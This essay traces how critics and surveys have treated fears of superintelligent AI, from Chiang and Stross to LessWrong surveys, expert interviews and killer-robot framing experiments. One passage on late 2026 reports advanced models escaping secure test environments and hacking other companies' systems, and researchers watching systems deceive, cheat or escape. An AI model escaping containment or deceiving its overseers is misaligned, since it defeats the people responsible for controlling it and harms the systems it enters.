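In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI whose job is to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. That December, Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, asked why so many technologists found this plausible. He thought it was because they already worked for start-ups that behaved similarly, pursuing exponential growth, trying to destroy their competitors and ignoring the damage to everyone else. He wrote that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

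Chiang did not accuse the people giving these warnings of lying. He considered whether technology companies were using the warnings to distract the public from their own conduct, but rejected the idea because Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain from a distraction, was fairly relaxed about AI.

He also found it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human yet be unable to step back and ask whether what it was doing was a good idea, as most adults can. He called this ability insight. Corporations already act without insight, he wrote, because capitalism does not reward the people in charge for using theirs. He thought it ironic that people wanted to give superintelligent machines good goals but had not done the same for Facebook or Amazon, and he suspected that designing a friendly AI was more fun than regulating an industry.

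Stross made a more detailed comparison later that month, at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He called corporations "slow AI". He said that the law treats them as persons, that they can outlive any employee, and that they keep human staff only while software cannot do the work more efficiently. Whatever a company sells, it must bring in revenue to survive, and Stross compared this to the paperclip maximiser's single goal. He described the car industry, together with oil, road building and accident insurance, as a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year. The novelist Cory Doctorow wrote on Boing Boing (2017) that he shared Chiang and Stross's view of corporations.

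The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang on his blog Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligences are alike, since both would pursue a narrow goal at the expense of other things people value. But he did not see how this showed that the fear of superintelligence was absurd. He pointed out that a fusion reactor works much like a star, and nobody concludes that fusion reactors are impossible.

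He distrusted the psychology too, because anyone who looks for such resemblances will find them. One could equally claim that Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and the technology industry became interested later. Bad behaviour in Hollywood is not evidence about the climate, even though film stars campaign against global warming.

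Some of Alexander's readers were dissatisfied that he had attacked Chiang's reasoning without giving any reason to think AI was dangerous. When one of them raised this, Alexander said he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang made one. The reader thought Chiang already had, by writing that superintelligence was such a vague idea that it might equally well be a kindly genie or a mathematician who did nothing but prove incomprehensible theorems. Another reader replied that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would make someone think most of them were safe to live with.

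Chiang's own comparison with corporations best answers his point about insight. The people in a company can step back and think, yet the company may still do whatever its incentives reward. Alexander's example was Facebook, whose staff know that people value friendships offline but whose business gains nothing from acting on it. A machine could likewise understand that its makers would be horrified and carry on regardless. If Chiang was right about corporations, they are evidence that a capable system can pursue a harmful goal, and one commenter sensibly proposed worrying about both corporations and AI.

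Stross is less open to this criticism because, as another of Alexander's readers noted, he used the history of corporations to predict how AI would behave, not to prove that the fear was absurd.

The claim that people who feared AI were originally describing themselves is almost impossible to test, and the dates count against it. Good described his machine in 1965 and Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in 2003, long before Musk's strawberry example. But Alexander's history is slightly too simple. Yudkowsky made his remark on the largely libertarian Extropians list, where people may well have found it easier to imagine an unrestrained competitor than, for example, civil servants would have.

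### Religion in technical dress

The oldest of these objections is that belief in the singularity is a religion. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, made a version of it in his 2000 essay "One Half of a Manifesto". He described a creed among his colleagues that treated people as a kind of computer and expected machines to become masters of matter and life. Lanier thought bad software would prevent this, because programs had remained unreliable while chips grew faster. In 2010, he called the creed a new religion in the *New York Times*.

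Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric, set out a more elaborate theory on his blog Amor Mundi. In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), he used the word "superlative" for talk that attributes to technology a will of its own and an almost sacred importance. He thought such talk borrowed religious images, met a religious need for meaning, and encouraged groupthink and contempt for the body. His main concern was political, because he argued that forecasts about distant machines do their damage in the present by feeding hype and persuading people that a small elite should make decisions that belong to everyone.

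The critics of 2016 and 2017 also compared these beliefs to religion. Cegłowski counted four routes to immortality in the beliefs that go with superintelligence, from medical nanotechnology to backup copies kept by whoever runs our simulated universe. Stross called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and traced it to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov through his disciple, the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. He saw Roko's basilisk as a reinvention of original sin and Satan. Kelly compared believers to the Micronesian islanders who prayed after the Second World War for aircraft to return with more cargo.

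The most useful reply came from Nick Tarleton, a reader of Carrico's blog who sympathised with the singularity movement. He agreed that ideas that sound religious are usually wrong, but wrote that "reality is under no obligation to always conform" to that rule. He argued that whether a small group could build a machine powerful enough to give the group an advantage over everyone else was largely a technical question, which Carrico was refusing to discuss. Another commenter asked in what year discussing nuclear weapons would first have been useful. MIRI later made a similar argument, that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart only by looking at the arguments and the results.

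Carrico did not think he needed to join the technical debate. He wrote that monks who argue about how many angels fit on a pin may be clever and careful, but nobody has to enter the monastery to judge the subject. His friend Jim Fehlinger added that the movement had not shown the wider intellectual world that its machines were plausible, which was a fair point in 2007. Tarleton's reply was correct, but his side still had to make the technical case, and three years later Goertzel still could not find a systematic statement of it.

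The religious comparison is most useful as a warning about motive, and is little help in judging the machine itself. People who hope to live for ever, or to save the world, have reasons to believe besides the evidence, as Vinge admitted about himself in 1998. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in *Asterisk* magazine, answered a more recent version of the charge by noting that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world made a group a religion, many political parties and charities would be religions too.

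Sterling's answer to Edge shows what can go wrong when a critic judges an idea by how it sounds. He wrote that Google was a commercial business and was not going to pay for the end of the human era. About a year later, Google bought DeepMind, whose founders had set out to build general AI.

### Why so many sceptics wrote science fiction

Some of these writers had to explain themselves because readers mistook their plots for their opinions. Stross gave this as his reason for writing in 2011, and Naam, who also taught at Singularity University, gave a similar one. Writers who had used an idea in fiction also knew how much they had invented to make it work. Chiang told Billy Perrigo of *Time* that a computer that makes itself smarter was "a really interesting story idea", but that it was jarring to hear people talk about it as something that would actually happen. Stross insisted that science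 fiction authors are entertainers and complained that rich technologists "mistook a dystopia for a road map", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted.

In *The Interview* (2026), Doctorow says science fiction writers are bad at prediction but can be good critics of technology, because good science fiction is about who the gadgets do things for and who they do things to. This focus leads naturally to questions about owners and workers, but it helps less in judging whether a program can improve itself.

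Editors and readers also paid attention to novelists because they were well known and wrote well. BuzzFeed invited Chiang to contribute to a series by writers on the forces that shaped 2017. Many novelists took the other side, beginning with Vinge, so the sceptics' prominence is poor evidence of what science fiction writers in general believed.

People often said "It is only science fiction" to end the conversation. Cegłowski deliberately avoided doing this. He noted that the computer that takes over the world is a staple of the genre, but said that enough serious people believed in it that he had to answer them. The remark becomes an argument when a critic can point to a step that a story would skip. Stross said that the singularity story contains several places where "a miracle happens", and Kelly gave the example of a machine that thinks hard for a day and emerges with a working fusion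 reactor.

The sceptic Cegłowski also generalised from fictional evidence. He supported his claim that complex minds have complex motives with a robot from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, which despairs on learning that its purpose is to pass the butter. He illustrated the weakness of lone geniuses with the Professor in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*. In reply to his argument about emus, MIRI remarked that films and novels give humans a fair chance in wars against machines because it makes better drama.

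Cegłowski wanted the industry to read the science fiction of Stanisław Lem, a Polish novelist who had lived through war and dictatorship and understood the limits of utopian plans. MIRI found a passage in Lem's *The Investigation* (1959) in which two rival powers build ever larger strategic computers until people lose control of the decisions. MIRI added that this did not prove Lem would have agreed with MIRI.

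### The objections in late 2026

These arguments still circulate. In June, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk. In November, the psychologist Steven Pinker returned to intelligence and doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

The claim that nobody would want a self-directed machine has held up worst. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, for the commercial reasons MIRI gave. Stross was right that companies would not try to sell machines that are lazy or want to watch football, but the machines they do sell are not limited to the role of a "serving hand". In October, Finn referred to recent revelations that advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Those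 incidents also weaken the argument from Hawking's cat, because programs without bodies got into systems where their makers did not want them.

Kelly's prediction about specialised machines has also held up poorly. A single language model can now write software, discuss poetry and work on new mathematics, and general models do many jobs better than earlier specialised programs. He was right that such a model is very unlike a human mind and that its abilities are uneven. Cegłowski feared that people would have to look after a young AI for decades before it became capable, but that did not happen.

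Cegłowski described the technology of 2016 accurately, and training neural networks on large amounts of data took it much further than most people expected. He was wrong to think this reliance on data made self-improvement unlikely, since AI systems now help to design and test their successors.

People still raise the "thinkism" objection in the debate over how far this can go. Davidson questions how much AI labour can achieve without more computing power, which is Kelly's point about the collider applied to AI research. The complaint that nobody could test any of this is weaker now that researchers can watch real systems deceive, cheat or escape, but they still cannot run an experiment on a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

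The objections about power have grown stronger as AI has spread, though some critics now take them further than Chiang did in 2017. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes human extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes of technology "prophets" who present a God-like machine as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Companies may well benefit from such talk today, but members of mailing lists were making the argument years before any of today's leading AI companies existed.

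Chiang is still sceptical, and argued in an essay in *The Atlantic* this June that a chatbot is not conscious. According to Toohey's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (2026), Chiang pointed out that a language model can produce a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without bringing either man to life, and that the helpful assistant a user talks to is just as fictional. Even if he is right, this does not make the system safe. MIRI said in 2017 that a machine might pursue goals flexibly without being conscious, and a chatbot that isn't conscious can still spend money if it has access to a bank account.

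In October Chiang talked to the novelist Charlie Jane Anders in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. Anders worried that stories about thinking machines now serve as advertising for chatbots. Chiang replied that no author can be sure of being understood, and that nothing could be straightforward enough for Elon Musk to read it as its author intended. He suggested setting such stories in the distant future, an alternative past or an invented world, or writing about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible.

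Chiang also endorsed a definition by the writer Ali Alkhatib, who calls AI a political project to move authority away from individuals and towards centralised power. He said it was easy to see how AI helps capital against labour but "very hard to see how AI helps labor against capital". This argument, unlike his one about insight, does not depend on AI being limited. Workers can bargain because employers need them, so his concern becomes more justified as machines can do more without them.

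## Surveys and interviews with forum members and AI researchers

The sceptical essayists wrote a lot about what sort of people feared AI but offered hardly any data. LessWrong members, meanwhile, ran six surveys of the forum's readers between 2009 and 2016, and from 2011 people with ties to the forum also asked AI researchers about the danger. Later, academics interviewed researchers about the fiction they read and studied the forum using anthropological methods.

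### How readers found LessWrong

Scott Alexander, who then wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, ran the forum's first five surveys. The first drew 166 responses in 2009, the second 1,090 in 2011 and the third 1,195 in 2012. According to *2014 Survey Results*, 1,636 people took part in 2013 and 1,503 in 2014. The 2016 survey had more than 3,000 respondents, but according to *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis*, it focused on the forum's "diaspora", people who had moved to related blogs and groups. Almost two-thirds of its respondents regularly read Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and only 13 per cent regularly read LessWrong, so its results are hard to compare with earlier ones.

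*2011 Survey Results* reports that readers had an average age of 27, and that 89 per cent were men and 43 per cent were students. About a third were computer scientists, but only 43 people, or 4 per cent, were involved in AI. These surveys therefore mostly record the opinions of interested people outside the field.

In 2011, 302 respondents had been reading since Overcoming Bias. Another 259 had followed a link from a blog, 196 had come through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, 121 through a friend and 96 through a search engine. The story was less than two years old but accounted for a quarter of those who had arrived after the Overcoming Bias period. In 2012 it accounted for 262 respondents, nearly as many as had been reading since Overcoming Bias. More than half of all respondents that year had read every chapter so far, and one described the site as a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff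 from Harry Potter".

These figures are better evidence of recruitment than a famous reader's memories, because Alexander also counted the people who found the forum in other ways. But he could count only those who stayed. Nobody knows how many people enjoyed the story and never visited the forum, or how many of the 196 would have found the forum without the story. Joining a forum about reasoning also doesn't mean that someone came to believe AI is dangerous.

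### The catastrophe members thought most likely

Alexander asked respondents in 2011 and 2012 to choose the most likely global catastrophe. In 2012 he defined a global catastrophe as a disaster that would kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100.

| Catastrophe | Votes in 2011 | Votes in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 272 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 160 |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 155 |
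| Environmental collapse | 145 | 171 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 137 |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 99 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 49 |
| Asteroid | 46 | 43 |

AI trailed the top answer by 14 votes in 2011, a gap small enough to be chance, but in 2012 it fell to third place, 112 votes behind engineered pandemics. Respondents in computing professions answered much the same way in 2012, with 14 per cent choosing AI and 24 per cent an engineered pandemic. One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, because 38.5 per cent of respondents had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's Sequences but only 16.5 per cent had picked AI.

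The wording of the question explains part of this. In 2011 the median guess for the date of the singularity was 2080, and a quarter of the guesses were 2150 or later, so many members expected superintelligence to arrive too late to kill anyone by 2100. A pandemic might also kill 90 per cent of humanity and leave enough people to rebuild. A member who cared mainly about extinction could therefore choose a pandemic as the most likely disaster and still think AI was the most important one to work on.

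Another member reanalysed 822 people's answers from 2011, combining their forum reputation, their reading of the Sequences and their time in the community into a single measure of commitment. The more committed members were more likely to choose AI, expected the singularity sooner and gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 safely. The Sequences may have persuaded them, or people who already found the subject convincing may have read more and stayed longer. A survey that asks each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

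Members were more united on how a takeoff would happen. *Survey Results*, the write-up of the 2009 survey, reports that 85 people on the forum, which began with Yudkowsky's posts, preferred his version of the singularity, while 29 preferred Hanson's and 52 expressed no opinion. The audience at Jane Street in 2011 was far more evenly split. The 2009 members were less inclined to agree with Yudkowsky about his fiction. Of the 102 who cared how *Three Worlds Collide* ended, a third preferred the ending in which humanity accepts the aliens' terms.

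All these results come from people who selected themselves by visiting a website in a given month, seeing a post and choosing to fill in a long form, so the usual margin of error for a random sample of 1,090 people, about three percentage points, doesn't apply. People who had found the forum absurd were no longer there to answer. But the sample also missed some of the most devoted members. Alexander mentioned friends whose lives centred on the community but who had never heard of the survey because they mostly went to meetups or used the chat channel. The bias could therefore run in either direction. *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016) also reports that respondents answered fewer questions towards the end and skipped tricky ones.

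### Kruel's interviews

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who posted as XiXiDu, began e-mailing scientists about AI risk and publishing their answers on the forum. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, counts 37 experts in *Kruel AI Interviews*. Most worked on AI, but LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* also lists a mathematician, a statistician and the historian Richard Carrier. According to AI Impacts, the series probably ended in 2012, but Kruel gives its dates as 2011–2013 in *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*.

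Twenty people gave full numerical answers about when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance, 2035 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent. In the same year, forum members had put the singularity at 2080. The questions differed, and Kruel had chosen several interviewees because they were trying to build general AI. Still, the experts who dismissed the danger generally had reasons other than thinking the technology was centuries away.

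Kruel also asked for the probability of human extinction from "badly done AI", meaning a self-modifying general AI that nobody had proved safe. Most of his respondents seem to have found this implausible. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist, put it below 1 per cent and the computer scientist Tim Finin at 0.001. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer disagreed. He considered it certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

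*Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* includes answers from Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research. He thought that once machines could do about 80 per cent of human jobs, there was a 50 per cent chance that one would become vastly superhuman within days, and a 90 per cent chance within five years. Yet he put the chance of human extinction this century at 0.01 per cent. Forum members noticed the mismatch, and one suggested that Nilsson was imagining machines that companies had built to do jobs, such as a bot that fills orders for paperclips but has no goal for how many paperclips exist.

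Hayes said he was confident because he expected a superintelligent machine to have no feelings about people, friendly or hostile. He compared it to an unworldly scholar who only wants to think about the questions people bring him. A forum member replied that this indifference was the problem, since a machine that cared only about answering a hard question would want more computers to answer it with. Hayes took "unfriendly" to mean hostile, while on LessWrong it described any AI whose goals did not include human welfare.

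Several experts brought up films, though Kruel's question had not mentioned them. William Uther thought "'Terminator' style machines run amok" were not very likely. Peter Bentley thought a self-aware AI taking over the world, "as they like to show in the movies", was less likely than a pot plant doing so. Hayes mentioned HAL, and an anonymous expert who declined to give any estimates wrote that such speculation was best left to science fiction writers. A forum member complained that even well-informed people took "human-level intelligence" to mean the humanlike machines of fiction, and then criticised those machines.

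Science fiction seems to have made these experts harder to persuade. Kruel had asked about a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe, and some of them responded by dismissing the idea of a robot uprising. But science fiction does not explain all of their scepticism. Hayes also argued that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification, and that a program that learns, like a person who learns, becomes better informed but not more intelligent.

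LessWrong members pointed out problems with Kruel's method. One warned that the loaded questions might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments later. Others ridiculed the answers in comments the experts could read. "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," one expert wrote. In the edit history of the wiki page on LessWrong, one person called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out" and another pointed out that Kruel had asked members to improve the questions before he started. Marvin Minsky, the first person Kruel wrote to, never replied.

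In a LessWrong interview that later became well known, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. Years later, TIME cited the 2028 forecast in a profile, and Legg told the magazine that he had first made it about a decade before the interview. He was therefore using LessWrong to state publicly a view he had formed before the forum existed.

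### Larger surveys of researchers

In July 2008, before Kruel's interviews, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The only other risk with a median that high was weapons made with molecular nanotechnology.

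Participants' median estimates were 10 per cent for an engineered pandemic that killed at least a billion people and 2 per cent for one that killed everybody. For AI, both medians were 5 per cent. The typical answers therefore gave almost no chance to an AI disaster that killed a billion people but not everybody, which suggests that participants had in mind a single overwhelming machine rather than, for example, a series of failures in power grids or weapons. However, they were attending a conference about catastrophes, so their answers cannot represent scientists in general.

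The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom carried out a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They received 170 answers (31 per cent). They asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would one day exist and to estimate its long-run effect on humanity. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that the effect would be extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe.

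The groups behind that average differed widely. People from the general AI conferences gave 24 per cent, while the most cited authors gave 8 per cent. The conference participants were also more than twice as likely to reply (65 per cent against 29) and made up about two-fifths of the sample. Those who thought the subject foolish had little reason to answer, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased.

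Collections of quotations like Kruel's could show that worry about AI had moved beyond the fringe, but not how many researchers shared it, as Grace (2017) explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. To get a better sample, Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, and several colleagues wrote in 2016 to all 1,634 people who had published at the two main machine learning conferences in 2015. About 350 answered, or 21 per cent. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. The median chance given for an extremely good result was 20 per cent.

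Grace's team also described to respondents an argument by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, that did not involve robots. He argued that a system pursuing an objective that leaves out something people care about will often push the missing thing to an extreme. About 70 per cent thought this was at least a moderately important problem, and only 11 per cent said it was not a real one, but more than 60 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. These researchers were much less scornful than those Kruel had questioned. The wording may have helped, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a great deal of publicity had also appeared in the meantime, and the respondents were different.

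The dates depended heavily on the wording. Researchers gave an even chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace's team asked other researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and they gave an even chance within 122 years, although doing every occupation is only part of doing every task. If a change of wording can add 77 years, the answers are a poor guide to when anything will happen.

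| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% (average) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | about 350 | 21% | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% (median), 9% (average) |

The 2023 round is the best available comparison because its questions were nearly the same. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers added a few questions over the years and invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two. The *FAQ* also mentions a 2024 round. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047. Even the 2023 forecasts predate AI systems proving major theorems and writing most of the leading companies' code.

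The fall from 18 to 5 per cent in the table does not mean that researchers became less worried. Müller and Bostrom reported an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the 5 per cent is a median. In 2023 the average was nearly double the median for this reason. Müller and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI also required only that it could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The steady median of 5 per cent is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems, because people who think something is unlikely but possible tend to pick a round number.

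These surveys cannot link researchers' estimates to novels or forums, because nobody asked researchers where their estimates came from. They do show that by 2016 worry about extinction extended beyond people who had learned it from LessWrong or science fiction clubs, which rules out one version of the sceptics' case. Most researchers still thought extinction unlikely.

### What researchers say about their reading

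Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard asked about fiction directly. For *What AI researchers read* they interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure, and combined the interviews with evidence that others had already published. They found six areas in which literature played a part:

- **Research focus.** A network researcher said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* had not given his team its ideas but had made them think about a cooler interface.
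- **Career choice.** One interviewee had wanted to become a real version of Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Asimov's stories.
- **Community.** Researchers used shared stories to talk to one another and to students.
- **Communication with the public.** Researchers used stories as examples, or as a starting point for explaining how the science differed.
- **Ethics.** One researcher found the films of Andrei Tarkovsky useful for thinking about minds, and another named Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*.
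- **Possible futures.** Interviewees used fiction to imagine the societies that their research might lead to.

*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes the interviews for general readers. The works that came up ranged from *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars* to Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Banks's Culture novels. One researcher who worked on computers that recognise emotion said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Science fiction dominated discussions of future societies. The interviews suggested that most of the influential stories were by white British and American men.

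Two communal areas at one large British research centre are named after Asimov and Banks. A researcher there took this as a sign that she should read them. Dillon worries that such shared reading may admit some people to the field and keep others out. The Sequences played a similar role on LessWrong, though members openly told newcomers to read them.

Dillon is sceptical about the usual stories of direct influence. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a technical magazine, though people often credit his fiction. Clarke's fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky, who spent six months with scientists at a national laboratory trying and failing to design a pulley to haul things into space. Dillon says such cases are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal.

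The list of six does not include changing anyone's estimate of how dangerous AI is, which matters for the debate about AI risk. Ethics comes closest, but the examples are about what minds are and how researchers should behave. When *The Terminator* came up, researchers often had to explain it away, as Kruel's experts had.

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard called their work a pilot study and meant it as a basis for larger ones. Interviews with twenty people in one country can show that a kind of influence exists, but not how common it is. The AI researchers they interviewed also knew the questions were about books, which would encourage them to find some connection. There was no comparison group, such as chemists or accountants, who might have told similar stories.

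People are also often wrong about what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. A researcher who says that Asimov led her into robotics may be right, or she may have settled on a plausible explanation years later. Someone who denies that films affected his view of AI might also be wrong.

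Self-reports are much more reliable about simpler matters, such as whether someone has read a book, which website sent them to a forum, or what comparison they use to explain their work. Accounts of influence are more convincing when an older document supports them. The evidence for Yudkowsky's debt to Vinge is strong because he was arguing about Vinge's ideas on a public mailing list in 1998, long before anyone interviewed him about it.

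### Fieldwork on AI anxiety

The anthropologist Beth Singler avoided some of these problems by observing what people said to one another. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university in March 2016 and read LessWrong without posting. In an approach she calls an anthropology of anxiety, she records when people express fear, what form the fear takes and which wider stories it draws on.

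About sixty people, mostly young white men, came to the conference. A speaker whom Singler calls E argued that technology should abolish suffering, and the audience asked whether this would lead to *Brave New World*. E replied that Huxley's society was stagnant, whereas happier people would be more active and explore. The conference took place during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and one speaker was pleased to have won a bet on when such a victory would happen. Singler found someone on Twitter who had watched the same match and was now scared.

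She also collected reactions to a 2018 video in which a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics jumped over obstacles. People on Twitter wrote "Kill it now" and asked whether anyone remembered Skynet, the murderous AI of the Terminator films. She repeatedly saw online posts that expressed fear, borrowed from science fiction or joked through memes. Posts on LessWrong were much longer and consisted mostly of philosophical argument. This is evidence that film imagery was more typical of the general public than of the forum.

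Singler nevertheless uses LessWrong as her example of "existential despair", mainly because of Roko's basilisk. She quotes Yudkowsky, who said at the time that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. In her interpretation, AI frightens people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they do not expect to find one. She adapted this idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who explained taboos about dirt as a reaction to matter out of place.

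The 2016 diaspora survey had a long section on the basilisk, which helps show how common this despair was. Of those who answered, 72 per cent thought Roko's argument was wrong, and 23 per cent thought it had some logic but did not apply in practice. Only 75 people, or 5 per cent, said it was correct, and eight of those admitted elsewhere in the survey that they did not know what it was. About a fifth had felt some anxiety about it, if only for a few seconds. Ninety-three people, or 6 per cent, had worried for a day or longer, and four said they had worried for years.

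These figures make it hard to describe the whole community as despairing. In the surveys of 2009, 2011 and 2012, the median respondent also gave humanity an 80 per cent chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster that killed nine-tenths of all people. But the survey came six years after the post, and anyone it had badly hurt might have left. Singler's kind of research is useful for finding a few intense reactions that averages hide. It is less useful when a reader treats the most dramatic thread in a forum's history as typical of the thousands of others.

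### Lepore on misreading

In August 2026 the American historian Jill Lepore published *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, about what she sees as corporate-owned machines replacing elected government. She traces this idea through science fiction back to the 1860s, the decade of Samuel Butler's letter. She argues that the people now building the artificial state read a lot of science fiction but read it badly. In *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, an interview with Kane, she credits Ted Chiang with understanding their mistake.

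Lepore's favourite example is E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). A woman lives alone in a room like a cell, where the Machine provides everything she needs. Her son tries to get her to come out, but she refuses. When the Machine breaks down, everybody dies. Lepore says the artificial state in fiction is "nearly always a nightmare", so leaders who want to build one must have missed the point.

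If she is right, a story's content is a poor guide to its effect, because a warning can inspire the thing it warns against. That would also weaken the more familiar complaint that frightening films taught people to fear AI. But her claim is hard to test, because technology leaders often mention books they like and seldom explain what they concluded from them. A founder may also cite a novel because it sounds impressive.

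The novels that several of these leaders name are an awkward exception. Banks's Minds provide everything, as Forster's Machine does, and the arrangement works. A billionaire who finds the Culture attractive has understood that part of the books correctly, but may have paid less attention to the Culture's having no billionaires, corporations or money.

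## Experiments and polls on science fiction and public opinion

Lepore thinks technology leaders admire stories meant as warnings. The more familiar complaint is that frightening stories make the public afraid of AI. Both claims assume that fiction changes people's minds. Researchers can test this by showing some people a story, or reminding them of one, and comparing their views with those of people shown something else. Much of this work concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control.

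### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in the spring of 2013, and critics quickly accused it of scaring people with a phrase from the movies. In a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre says he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" on autonomous weapons.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, interviewed leading campaigners and observed important campaign events. She used what she learned to expand existing theories of how science fiction affects politics. Other scholars had often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but had rarely investigated it. Campaigners who want diplomats to take them seriously have a reason to play down the films' influence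 in interviews, so watching them at work is a useful check on what they say.

Carpenter also tested the label on the public. In a 2013 YouGov survey, which she described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, 500 Americans answered a question about weapons in dry military language and another 500 answered one about "lethal robots". A second question compared "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and the wording made almost no difference. But every version asked about letting machines choose targets, which may alarm people whatever the weapons are called. The survey is therefore weak evidence on whether films had helped to make the idea alarming.

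A blog reader had the opposite worry, that a comic-book name would let opponents belittle the issue. Carpenter replied that she saw no sign of this in the survey either, and that campaigners had told her the label was mainly meant to attract the media.

She then ran a fuller experiment with her colleague Kevin Young. They describe it on the site Good Authority, in a reply to Ed Finn, who had argued in the *New York Times* that stories about rogue machines are a dangerous way to think about AI. Young and Carpenter showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions called the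 weapons "killer robots".

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if the film questions came first.

The link between heavy viewing and opposition is a correlation, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions but not what people had watched. Heavy viewers may differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology, and people who already find robots sinister may also enjoy films that portray them that way. The extra effect of the reminder among heavy viewers is better evidence of cause, since the order of the questions was unrelated to their tastes. But this result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are larger. The reminder could also only bring back films people had already seen,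 so the experiment could not show how those films affected them at the time.

A general effect of the reminder could also easily have gone unnoticed if it was only two or three percentage points. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about six points.

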